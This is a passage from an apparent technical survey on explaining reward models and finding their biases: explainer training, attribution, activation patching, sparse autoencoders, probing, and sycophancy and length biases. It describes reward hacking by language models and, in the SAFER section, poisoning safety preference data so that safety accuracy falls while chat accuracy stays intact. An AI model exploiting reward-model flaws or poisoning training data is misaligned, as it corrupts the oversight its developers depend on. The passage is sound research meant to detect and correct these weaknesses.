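He and colleagues train the explainer in two stages. It first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 response pairs. It then writes several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and the researchers use both tests to sort these into passes and failures. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected outputs, makes the explainer more likely to write explanations like those that passed. After training, the explainer can explain a new pair without any rewrites.

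They compared explainers on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The table shows how often explanations passed when the target was FsfairX, a 2024 reward model based on Llama 3. The trained explainer started from Qwen3-4B, a small open language model.

| Source of explanations | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
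| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Explainer, imitation only | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Explainer, after DPO | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

Imitating GPT-4o brought the explainer close to GPT-4o's level, and learning from the reward model's scores took it well beyond that level. The results for two other reward models were similar but less striking. The same explainer reached 41 and 43 percent, compared with 35 and 38 percent for GPT-4o.

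The comparison with contrastive explanations is less fair. For each pair in this test, GPT-4o chose three of the fifteen attributes on Jiang and colleagues' list. In the original method, a developer tests all fifteen and checks how each one affects the score, so an attribute with no effect isn't used as an explanation.

Even the best explainer's explanations fail at least one test about half the time. If a developer reads a single explanation without testing it, the odds are therefore roughly even that the behavior affects the score as claimed in both directions. When a test fails, the explanation may describe a behavior that doesn't affect the score, or the rewriting model may have made a poor edit.

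Many explanations probably fail simply because the higher-scoring response doesn't show the named behavior more clearly than the other. He and colleagues have a language model check for this before rewriting, and explanations that don't pass the check apparently count as failures. The pass rate of 27 percent is too low for ineffective edits alone to explain, since a rewrite with no systematic effect would still move the score in the expected direction about half the time. The trained explainer may therefore owe much of its advantage to naming real differences between the responses. Consistent with this, of the explanations that pass the removal test, 83 percent of the trained explainer's and 82 percent of GPT-4o's also pass the other test.

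Passing is also easy, because any change in the right direction counts. One explanation was that the higher-scoring response asked the user which type of wave they meant. Removing this question lowered the score from 4.63 to 4.31, so the explanation passed. But the two original responses scored 8.8 points apart, so the question accounts for very little of the difference.

An explanation can still be useful when the rewrite changes a lot. One prompt asks for the solution of $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is $v = -1$. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.81 to a response that works through several steps to a wrong answer, 24, and 2.39 to one that just gives another wrong answer, 4. According to the explainer, the first response scored higher because it explains its solution step by step. Removing the steps lowered its score by 3.59, to well below the other response's, so this rewrite is also a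 counterfactual in Jiang and colleagues' sense. A developer would learn that the model can give a worked solution a high score even when its answer is wrong.

He and colleagues also combined explanations from 100 pairs into 15 general preferences of RM-Mistral-7B. According to the list, the model gives higher scores to answers with little digression, but also to answers that add background and wider implications. Each preference may hold for different prompts. The list gives no weights, so a developer can't use it to predict which preference will affect the score more when a longer answer would add background.

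### Using explanations to correct a reward model

Some of these preferences have little to do with quality, and He and colleagues tried to train them out. For each reward model, they took 50 pairs and kept only explanations that passed both tests and came from pairs on which the reward model disagreed with people. GPT-5.5 then grouped the explanations into general patterns. For RM-Mistral-7B, there were six:

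- padding an answer with repetition;
- using more polished or formal language;
- restating details from the user's prompt;
- covering related topics nobody asked about;
- sounding more decisive;
- adding precise statements of uncertainty.

To create training data, GPT-4o added one of the patterns to the rejected response in pairs from a preference dataset. For example, it might follow "You can expect around 70% accuracy" with a second sentence repeating the estimate. A separate GPT-4o call kept only pairs in which the chosen response was still better and did not show the pattern. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of about 3,000 pairs remained. Training on them with the Bradley-Terry loss penalizes the reward model whenever the added pattern makes it score the worse response higher.

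He and colleagues mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones. They compared a reward model trained on this mix with the original reward model and with one trained on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether superficial features mislead a reward model, and JudgeBench tests its general ability to pick the better response.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
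|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | none | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | with targeted pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | none | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | with targeted pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | none | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | with targeted pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

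Ordinary pairs alone produced more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench for all three models. The targeted pairs helped more clearly on JudgeBiasBench, adding about 4 to 5 points more than ordinary pairs did for the first two models. They made almost no difference for Skywork-Reward-V2, the most recent of the three and the best to begin with. General ability changed little, though RM-Mistral-7B lost 1.3 points and Skywork-Reward-V2 lost 0.4 compared with the original models.

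The experiment shows that explanations can supply useful targets for retraining, but not that a developer needs them. Padding and a confident tone are familiar weaknesses, and He and colleagues didn't compare their six patterns with a list a developer might write without an explainer. About a fifth of the explainer's training examples came from datasets of responses that exploit reward models, so its training already covered biases of this kind.

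### Whether explanations help developers

No published study appears to have tested whether developers can use explanations like these to predict a reward model's scores or to repair the model. The studies relied almost entirely on language models and automatic measures for evaluation. Jiang and colleagues evaluated their rewrites by counting reversals and measuring how similar the texts were. Reber and colleagues used experiments with known answers and read samples of their rewrites.

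In He and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-5-mini made the rewrites and also rated the quality of both the explanations and the rewrites. It gave their rewrites an average of more than 9 out of 10. A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave similar ratings, but it comes from the same company and may miss some of the same flaws.

One of their tests comes close to measuring prediction. GPT-5-mini received a prompt, two responses and one explanation, and had to decide which response should score higher if the explanation were the only criterion. For FsfairX, it agreed with the reward model 92 percent of the time when the trained explainer wrote the explanations and 75 percent when GPT-4o did. But the explainer had already been told which response in the same pair scored higher. An explanation such as "uses bullet points" would pass whenever only the higher-scoring response had bullet points, even if they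 had no effect on the score.

In a better test, developers would study explanations for one set of comparisons and then predict the reward model's preferences between new responses, while a control group would see the same comparisons and scores without explanations. A similar experiment could test whether explanations help developers fix the reward model. Both groups would choose training data to add, and the researchers would measure which retrained model agrees better with people. Reber and colleagues also note that a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute doesn't directly show how a language model trained on its scores will behave. If numbered steps raise the score by half a point, the language model may start using them everywhere, or it may find another feature that raises it more.

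## Tracing a score through the model's internal activations

A developer can study how a reward model gets from a response to a score by examining its activations, the numbers its layers compute along the way. Rewriting the response shows only which changes in the text affect the score. The last step of the computation is simple enough that any score can be split into parts that add up to it. It is much harder to work out what each part represents and whether the score really depends on it.

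### Splitting a score by layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which build up the hidden state by addition. The hidden state starts as a list of numbers for the token itself. Each layer then adds the output of an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the information at the current position. After $L$ layers, the hidden state at the last token is

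$$h = e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

where $e$ is the starting list and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $\ell$. The score is $w \cdot h + b$, so each term of the sum adds its own share:

$$r = w \cdot e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell) + b$$

Calculating these shares is called attribution. In a model with two layers, the token's starting list might contribute 0.2, the first layer 0.1 and −0.3, and the second layer 0.5 and 1.3. If $b$ is zero, the score is 1.8. The difference between two responses' scores can be split in the same way, and $b$ cancels out.

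The software library *reward-lens*, by Mohammed Suhail Nadaf, does this calculation for many public reward models. Most of these models rescale the final hidden state before passing it to the output layer. Nadaf treats the rescaling as part of $w$, which makes the split slightly inexact.

Nadaf applied the library to about 695 RewardBench pairs, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and ArmoRM. For both models, the MLP in the last layer was almost always among the ten largest contributors. In Skywork, the preferred response's lead typically didn't reach half its final size until about 90 percent of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, the lead reached half its final size earlier, at 64 to 78 percent on average depending on the category, and that point varied much more from pair to pair.

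The two models' scores have different scales. Skywork's average gap was between 4.5 and 9.4 points, depending on the category, while ArmoRM's was between 0.02 and 0.10. A contribution of 0.05 would be negligible in Skywork but could decide a comparison in ArmoRM, so raw contributions aren't comparable between models. The ArmoRM results also don't describe the score ArmoRM normally returns, because the library averages the 19 attribute heads, whereas ArmoRM's gate weights them differently for each prompt.

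### Contribution and effect

A component can be essential to a score without contributing to it directly. Suppose an early layer detects that a career answer gives a source for its salary figure, and a late layer turns this information into 2 points. Attribution assigns both points to the late layer and none to the early layer, but the answer wouldn't get those points without the early layer.

Activation patching measures this dependence. The model processes the preferred response and the rejected one, and the library records each component's output. The model then processes the preferred response again while the library replaces one component's output with the one recorded from the rejected response. The change in the score is that component's effect. If the rejected career answer has no source, patching either layer in the example lowers the score by 2.

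Nadaf ranked each model's 64 components (an attention component and an MLP in each of 32 layers) twice, once by the size of their contribution and once by the size of their effect. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

| Category of the pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
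| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In the helpfulness pair for Skywork, the last layer's MLP made the largest contribution, 5.60, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first layer's MLP had the largest effect, 30.31, although that MLP's contribution was unremarkable.

Patching an early layer has a large effect because every later layer builds on its output. Nadaf attributes the small effects of patching late layers to redundancy, meaning that other components carry the same information and make up for the loss.

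The result for the last layer's MLP more likely comes from how the library lines up responses of different lengths than from redundancy. The library swaps activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter response. If the preferred response is longer, the MLP's output at its last token stays the same, so patching the last layer can't change the score. Redundancy can't fully explain the result, because no later component could make up for the change. The MLP's output at the last token goes straight into the sum, so swapping it there should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses.

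The effect of 30.31 is also hard to interpret, because it is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 for helpfulness pairs. Patching the first layer combines the words of one response with information about the words of another, which may produce activations the model never normally computes. The library has a check for abnormal activations, but the comparison apparently didn't include it.

The comparison covers only one pair per category for each model, so it shows that contribution and effect can differ sharply in a reward model, but not how often they do. Developers may still be tempted to rely on attribution because it takes about 10 seconds per pair, while patching all 64 components takes about half an hour.

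Changing the activations doesn't always provide new information. Nadaf found a direction in the hidden state for each of six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, by averaging the difference between texts that show the concept and texts that don't. Adding the agreement direction to Skywork's activations raised the score steadily, by about 1 point per unit. But if the direction was added at the final layer, the library's default, the formula for the score already predicts a straight line. For all six concepts, the measured slope is 2.8 to 2.9 times the direction's alignment with $w$, which fits this explanation. The test therefore shows which directions raise the score at the output layer, but not whether the model uses them to represent those concepts.

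### Sparse autoencoders

A developer who knows that the last layer contributed 5.60 points still doesn't know what the layer responded to. The individual numbers in a hidden state (4,096 in Skywork's) reveal little about this either, because each usually helps represent many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the hidden state as a small number of active features out of a very large set. One common design computes

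$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - c)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + c$$

Here $x$ is a hidden state, $c$ is a learned list of constants and $z$ is the strengths of all the features. TopK keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The second formula rebuilds the hidden state from the active features. Each feature has a direction $d_i$, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, it tends to learn features that each correspond to a recognizable pattern in the text.

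If the autoencoder is applied to the final hidden state, the score becomes approximately a sum over features:

$$r \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

A feature with a strength of 4 and a $w \cdot d_i$ of −0.5 lowers the score by 2 points. The sum of these contributions only approximates the score because the rebuilt hidden state isn't perfect.

The features are unlabeled, so researchers usually collect the passages in which a feature is active and ask a language model such as GPT-4o to describe what the passages have in common.

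In the 2024 LessWrong post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Logan Riggs tried this on a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Riggs used autoencoders with about 32,000 features at each of six layers, estimated which 300 features affected the score most, then removed those one at a time and recomputed the score.

Some influential features were superficial. One was active on the words "I don't know", and removing it raised a response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Several others lowered the score of responses with web addresses. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Telling users that they were right and the model was wrong also raised scores. Removing the features behind these preferences usually closed only part of the score gap.

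One commenter traced the reward model's lower scores for web addresses to its training data. Only the rejected response contained a web address in 940 pairs, and only the chosen response did in 199. Another commenter asked whether a developer could have found the same patterns just by reading high-scoring responses. Riggs thought features could work better, because they show what else changes when a developer edits a response, but hadn't compared the two approaches. Riggs also expected a more capable reward model to have fewer such flaws.

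### Building a reward model from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the features part of the reward model itself. To build their model, SARM, they first trained an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using ordinary web text. They then removed all the layers above it and computed the score directly from the features:

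$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, w_i$$

Finally, the weights $w_i$ and the remaining layers were trained with the Bradley-Terry loss while the autoencoder was kept fixed. The weighted sum equals the score exactly, because the text can affect the score only through that sum.

One feature, which GPT-4o labeled "calculations and programming", has a positive weight, while another, labeled "harmful actions and advice", has a negative weight. A developer can find the features that affected a score most by multiplying each active feature's strength by its weight.

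The list can be long because the settings for the larger model allow up to 192 of 65,536 features to be active at once. Some of these features may also have little to do with quality. If the calculation feature is equally active in right and wrong answers to a math prompt, it raises all their scores by the same amount and works as a prompt offset.

SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, the highest score in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. A Skywork model with 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8, and two smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with an untrained layer of the same size, the 4.3-billion-parameter version's score fell to 68.4, so the trained features do help. A reward model can therefore build its score from features and still have good accuracy, although the study doesn't include an ordinary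 reward model with the same layers removed, which would show more directly how the design affects accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing a feature changes scores as expected. They chose the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose, while those for all other responses barely changed.

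Part of this result follows from the formula. If a feature has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5, doubling the weight must add 1 point. The experiment also suggests that the feature is mostly active in the intended responses. This is somewhat uncertain because the comparison group mixes bad responses to safety prompts with responses to every other kind of prompt, which could hide a change in the bad responses' scores. The experiment changed the feature's weight, not its strength, so it doesn't show whether making a response safer would make the feature more active.

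*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) objects that autoencoders usually learn their features separately from the reward, so the features needn't be relevant to preferences. SARM's autoencoder has this weakness because it learned from web text. The layers below it also changed during reward training, so a feature may now respond to something different. Zhang and colleagues labeled the features after this training, so the labels at least describe the finished model.

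### Using features to select training data

Features can be useful as a group even if some of their labels are wrong. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used them to find the preference pairs that teach a reward model most about safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations. To find features related to safety, they calculated

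$$s_i = \frac{A_i^+ - A_i^-}{A_i^+ + A_i^- + C}$$

where $A_i^+$ and $A_i^-$ are feature $i$'s total strength in the chosen and rejected responses, and $C$ is the average of $A_i^+ + A_i^-$ over all features. If the totals are 300 and 100 and $C$ is 100, $s_i$ is 0.4. The constant stops rare features from getting extreme values. With totals of 2 and 0, $s_i$ is only 0.02.

GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative values for relevance to safety, and the analysis used the 32 rated highest. For each response, Shi and colleagues added up the strengths of the features typical of chosen responses, subtracted the strengths of those typical of rejected ones, and divided the result by the response's length. A pair gets a high safety value if this measure is much higher for its chosen response than for its rejected one.

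They tested these values in two ways. In the poisoning test, which imitates an attack on the training data, they reversed the human choice in the pairs with the highest values. In the denoising test, they removed the pairs with the lowest values, which are more likely to contain mistakes. After each change, they trained a new reward model. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety and chat questions. With the original data, it scored 94.86 percent on safety and 89.11 percent on chat.

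| Pairs selected by | 5% reversed: safety | 5% reversed: chat | 4% removed: safety | 4% removed: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 93.92 | 84.64 | 94.32 | 92.74 |
| Score gap | 81.08 | 54.47 | 94.46 | 91.90 |
| Safety features | 75.14 | 90.50 | 96.46 | 90.86 |

Reversing the pairs selected by safety features lowered safety accuracy by almost 20 points without lowering chat accuracy. A developer who checks only general chat performance would miss this damage. Reversing pairs selected by score gap instead lowered safety accuracy less but severely reduced chat accuracy.

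The benefit of removing pairs was much smaller. Safety accuracy rose at all five removal rates, which ranged from 2 to 10 percent, and it rose most at 4 percent. Picking the best of five results makes the improvement look slightly larger than it probably is.

The poisoning test is good evidence that the features contain information about safety. It doesn't show that a developer needs an autoencoder to find it, because neither comparison method looks for safety directly. GPT-4o might have found similar pairs by reading them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) does report an advantage over raw hidden states in a related task, where autoencoder features make it easier to predict when altered text has reversed a model's preference.

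### Probing for particular qualities

A developer interested in a single quality, such as correctness, can use probing, which is simpler than using an autoencoder. Probing trains a small classifier to predict a label for that quality from the reward model's hidden state. If the classifier succeeds, the hidden state contains information about the quality.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a benchmark, MRMBench. It covers harmlessness, using labels from a safety dataset, and the five qualities rated in HelpSteer. The easy version has two labels for each quality, such as "helpful" and "unhelpful", and the hard version has three.

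GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the best 8-billion-parameter reward model in the results, averaged 79.6 percent on the easy version and 67.0 percent on the hard one. A baseline built on the same language model averaged 75.2 and 62.0 percent. On the easy version, the difference was largest for harmlessness (90.9 versus 80.4 percent) and was 2 to 5 points for the other qualities.

Some of the high accuracies mean little. On the easy complexity task, the classifiers for five reward models scored exactly 90.9 percent, the same as they would by giving every response the more common label.

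Probing also can't show that the score depends on the information a probe finds. A hidden state might encode complexity along a direction orthogonal to $w$, and complexity would then have no effect on the score. Wang, Huo and colleagues use a second method to try to identify the qualities a score depends on. They average the hidden states of responses with similar labels, then measure how far a new response's hidden state is from each average. They interpret a short distance to the harmlessness averages as a sign that the score depends on harmlessness.

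Distance is weak evidence for that conclusion because it doesn't involve $w$. In one of the paper's examples, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb is close to the harmlessness averages. That could be because the safety dataset contains many similar prompts, whereas HelpSteer, the source of the other averages, mostly covers ordinary requests.

The distances may still help identify scores that a developer shouldn't trust. Wang, Huo and colleagues trained a policy with PPO but skipped every response that was far from all the averages. GPT-4 preferred this policy's answers to the starting model's 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for ordinary PPO and 54.3 percent when they skipped the same number of responses at random. A reward model may well be less accurate on unfamiliar responses, which would explain the improvement whether or not the distances show what the score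 relies on.

### When a feature's label is wrong

The main objection to explaining scores with features is that a plausible label for a feature can be wrong. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They trained an autoencoder on the language model Llama 3.1's activations for 2,000 reasoning texts, half of which had received high rewards in reinforcement learning and half low ones.

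A small subset of the features separated the two groups clearly, scoring 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly distinct groups. All the features together scored 0.005. A natural label for the subset would be "good reasoning" features.

But the two groups also differed in form. Among the high-reward texts, 99 percent put a final answer in a box, compared with 69 percent of the low-reward texts. All the high-reward texts had a finished reasoning section, while 17 percent of the low-reward texts didn't. Nagilla and colleagues tested how well such differences identify the high-reward texts without access to activations. They measured how often a classifier ranks a random high-reward text above a random low-reward one. Guessing would score 0.50.

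| Information given to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| All words and phrases | 0.84 |
| All words and phrases except signs of a finished answer | 0.83 |
| Length, finished reasoning section and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly detect whether a solution is complete. But the table shows that the classifier did almost as well without the signs of a finished answer, so the groups evidently differ in wording in other ways too, and the features could reflect any of these differences. The researchers also selected the features for how well they separated these same texts, which inflates the figure of 0.79. An existing autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups at all.

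This experiment used a language model's activations rather than a reward model's, but SARM's labels raise the same doubt. Zhang and colleagues give three sample passages for the feature labeled "calculations and programming". Two state a final answer in a box, and the third reads like the closing sentence of an answer about code. The feature might therefore respond to the end of a technical answer rather than to calculation. One of the passages for "ethical considerations" is just an invitation to ask more questions.

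SAFER has a similar case. GPT-4o described the paper's top-ranked feature as detecting harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. But Shi and colleagues report a value of 0.59 for it, and by their formula a positive value means the feature is more active in the chosen, safer responses. The feature may respond to any mention of harm, including refusals that explain why a request is harmful.

Even an accurate label may not distinguish one feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that people had labeled by hand and found only 235 different labels, with "plural nouns" used for 101 features. A feature can also match its label most of the time but be inactive in arbitrary exceptions, where a different feature is active instead. *DECODE* (2026) points out that testing one feature at a time doesn't reveal this problem.

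Repeating the analysis can produce different features. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), some features don't reappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start, and the labels for these features are less reliable. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports trouble reproducing features that an earlier study found in preference data, although the two studies used different models to represent the responses.

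A developer can test a feature's label with the rewriting methods used to explain scores. For SARM's calculation feature, one rewrite removes the boxed answer and keeps the calculation, and another keeps the box but replaces the calculation with unrelated text. If the feature's strength drops only when the box is removed, the feature responds to the box, so the label is wrong. The developer could then set the feature to zero and recompute the score, to check how much of the change in score comes from this feature rather than from others the rewrite affected.

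## Finding where scores disagree with human preferences

A reward model with a pairwise accuracy of 90 percent still contradicts the human choice in one pair out of ten. If these errors follow a pattern, such as favoring vague answers, a language model trained on the scores can learn to exploit it. Researchers look for such patterns by testing features they already suspect and by searching without choosing features in advance. They have found that even highly ranked reward models respond to spurious features, which change the score even though people don't value them. Some corrections work, but they often make the scores worse in other ways.

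### Regressing scores on labeled features

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured what a reward model learned from the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. It compared two versions of a 435-million-parameter OpenAssistant model, one trained on three other datasets and one trained on those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each response for 19 features. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, are target features, which the model's developers wanted it to learn. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, are spoiler features, which it may have learned by accident.

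The first of SEAL's three metrics, feature imprint, comes from a regression of scores on these labels:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is a prompt with one of its responses, and $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The constant $\alpha_i$ is the same for both responses in pair $i$, so it absorbs the prompt offset, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score that the labels don't explain. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the imprint. For harmlessness it rose from −0.85 before training on HH-RLHF to 2.09 afterwards, so after training a harmless response scores about 2 points higher than a harmful one with the same other labels. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. A feature's imprint can include the effects of unlabeled features that usually accompany it.

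SEAL also reports a "reward shift", the angle between the vector of a pair's two scores before training and the vector after training. This measure is less reliable because it depends on the offset. If the scores change from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the angle is 37 degrees. Adding 10 to all four scores shrinks it to 5 degrees, although the gap between the two scores is unchanged both before and after training.

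Alignment resistance is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the chosen response doesn't score higher than the rejected one:

$$a^- = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(t_i^c) > r(t_i^r)\big]$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so this quantity is one minus the pairwise accuracy on the model's own training data. Training on HH-RLHF lowered this value from 43 to 26 percent. The table shows how the order of the pairs changed and how often GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the human choice.

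| Order before → after training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| wrong → right | 26% | 74% |
| right → right | 48% | 86% |
| wrong → wrong | 18% | 34% |
| right → wrong | 8% | 47% |

Some of the 26 percent may reflect disagreement among annotators rather than model error. If HH-RLHF's annotators agree with each other about as often as Ouyang and colleagues' labelers did, even a perfect reward model would contradict 16 to 27 percent of individual annotators' choices.

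To measure alignment robustness, Revel and colleagues had Mistral-7B reword a random 1 percent of the pairs without changing their meaning. They then fitted a second regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_0 + \sum_\tau \pi_\tau\,\big(t(\tau) - \hat t(\tau)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that rewording turns a correctly ordered pair into a misordered one, $\hat t(\tau)$ is the label after rewording, and $\pi_\tau$ is the robustness score. (The full version has separate coefficients for chosen and rejected responses, and for gaining and losing a feature.)

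Pairwise accuracy fell from 74 to 71 percent. Of the five features in this test, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13 percent when the chosen response became less positive and by 12 percent when the rejected response became more positive. Either change would raise a 10 percent chance of a new error to only about 11 percent, so sentiment probably explains little of the drop in accuracy. Mistral-7B may have made other changes that the labels don't capture, since each response was rewritten only once.

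### Showing people and reward models the same change

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to a feature by itself, which SEAL's regression doesn't show. It used controlled pairs, in which two versions of a response differ mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). For vagueness, one version of a career answer might recommend a particular evening course, while the other says that learning new skills can open doors. A language model wrote both versions using Reber and colleagues' double rewrite, so its accidental corrections should appear in both.

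Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided which version people preferred. Let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version, and let $H_i$ be 1 if the majority preferred the version with more of it and 0 if not. The two metrics are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - H_i\,\big|$$

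Skew is how often the reward model favors the feature. The miscalibration rate is how often the model disagrees with the majority of people, which is not calibration in the usual sense of accurate probabilities. The two measures can differ widely. If people prefer the jargon in pairs 1 and 2 of four, and the model prefers it in pairs 3 and 4, each prefers it half the time but they disagree on every pair. The model's skew is then 50 percent, the same as people's, and its miscalibration rate is 100 percent.

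Scores from the four reward models in the study, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, disagreed with the majority human preference in 39.4 percent of cases on average. They disagreed more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. Disagreement was lowest for list structure, at about 15 percent. The models gave lists the higher score in 89.5 percent of pairs, and people usually preferred lists too.

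A general preference for these features explains only part of the disagreement. The models' skew differed from people's by an average of 20.5 percentage points, so matching people's overall rate for each feature would still leave at least about 19 points of disagreement over which responses benefit from it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with preferences. On the controlled pairs, the average correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used list formatting, it was the chosen one 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4 percent of the time, a small imbalance that the reward models seem to have exaggerated.

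### Biases that a linear correction reduces

When human votes are the standard and a reward model disagrees with them about two closely matched responses, it is hard to tell whether the model or the voters are wrong. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) mostly used questions with known answers instead. It tested four recent reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench 2 and one older OpenAssistant model, DeBERTa.

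Each test comes with an attempted correction. Fein and colleagues find a direction $p$ for each feature by comparing average hidden states, as *reward-lens* does for concepts, and scale it to length 1. They then remove that direction from the hidden state $h$:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. In a reward model with the standard output layer, the correction subtracts $\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$ from the score. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, $p$ is the direction for verbosity, and $w \cdot p$ is 0.5. If $p \cdot h$ is 4 for a long answer and 1 for a short one, the correction subtracts 2 points from the long answer's score and 0.5 from the short one's.

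The test for length used school math problems, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a long correct answer. A reward model unaffected by length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. DeBERTa preferred the correct answer more often when it was long. Several of the newer models preferred it less often when it was long, apparently because their developers had overcompensated for the familiar preference for long answers. The correction narrowed the gap in both cases. On RewardBench 2 responses, it also reduced DeBERTa's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07.

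Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer also lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent, and all five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. After the correction, models still scored direct answers higher on questions they had got right, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong. All five also favored certain positions in a list of options, and the correction clearly reduced this bias for three of them.

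Combining all three corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. However, the effect of a correction depends on its strength, $\alpha$. In a related test of whether models score confident wording higher when the answer is right, the correlation for one Skywork model rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with $\alpha = 1$ but fell to 0.01 with $\alpha = 1.5$.

This treatment did little to reduce two other biases. To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table shows how often the model then favored that answer.

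| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Ideally, a model would follow the user's wrong suggestions 0 percent of the time (first column) and right ones 100 percent of the time (second column). AllenAI-Llama-8B is the most clearly sycophantic, following the user almost always when the user is right and more than half the time when the user is wrong. DeBERTa's result may be partly due to confusion from any change to the prompt, because it had answered all of these questions correctly, yet a correct suggestion made it favor another answer 40 percent of the time. Whenever removing the direction for agreement reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right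 ones or caused other harm.

The remaining bias concerns the style of particular language models. For each response, Fein and colleagues compared the probability one language model assigns to the text with the probabilities from nine other models, then correlated the result with the reward score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. This is weaker evidence of a bias, because a response that resembles a better model's writing may be better.

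### Scoring every possible one-token answer

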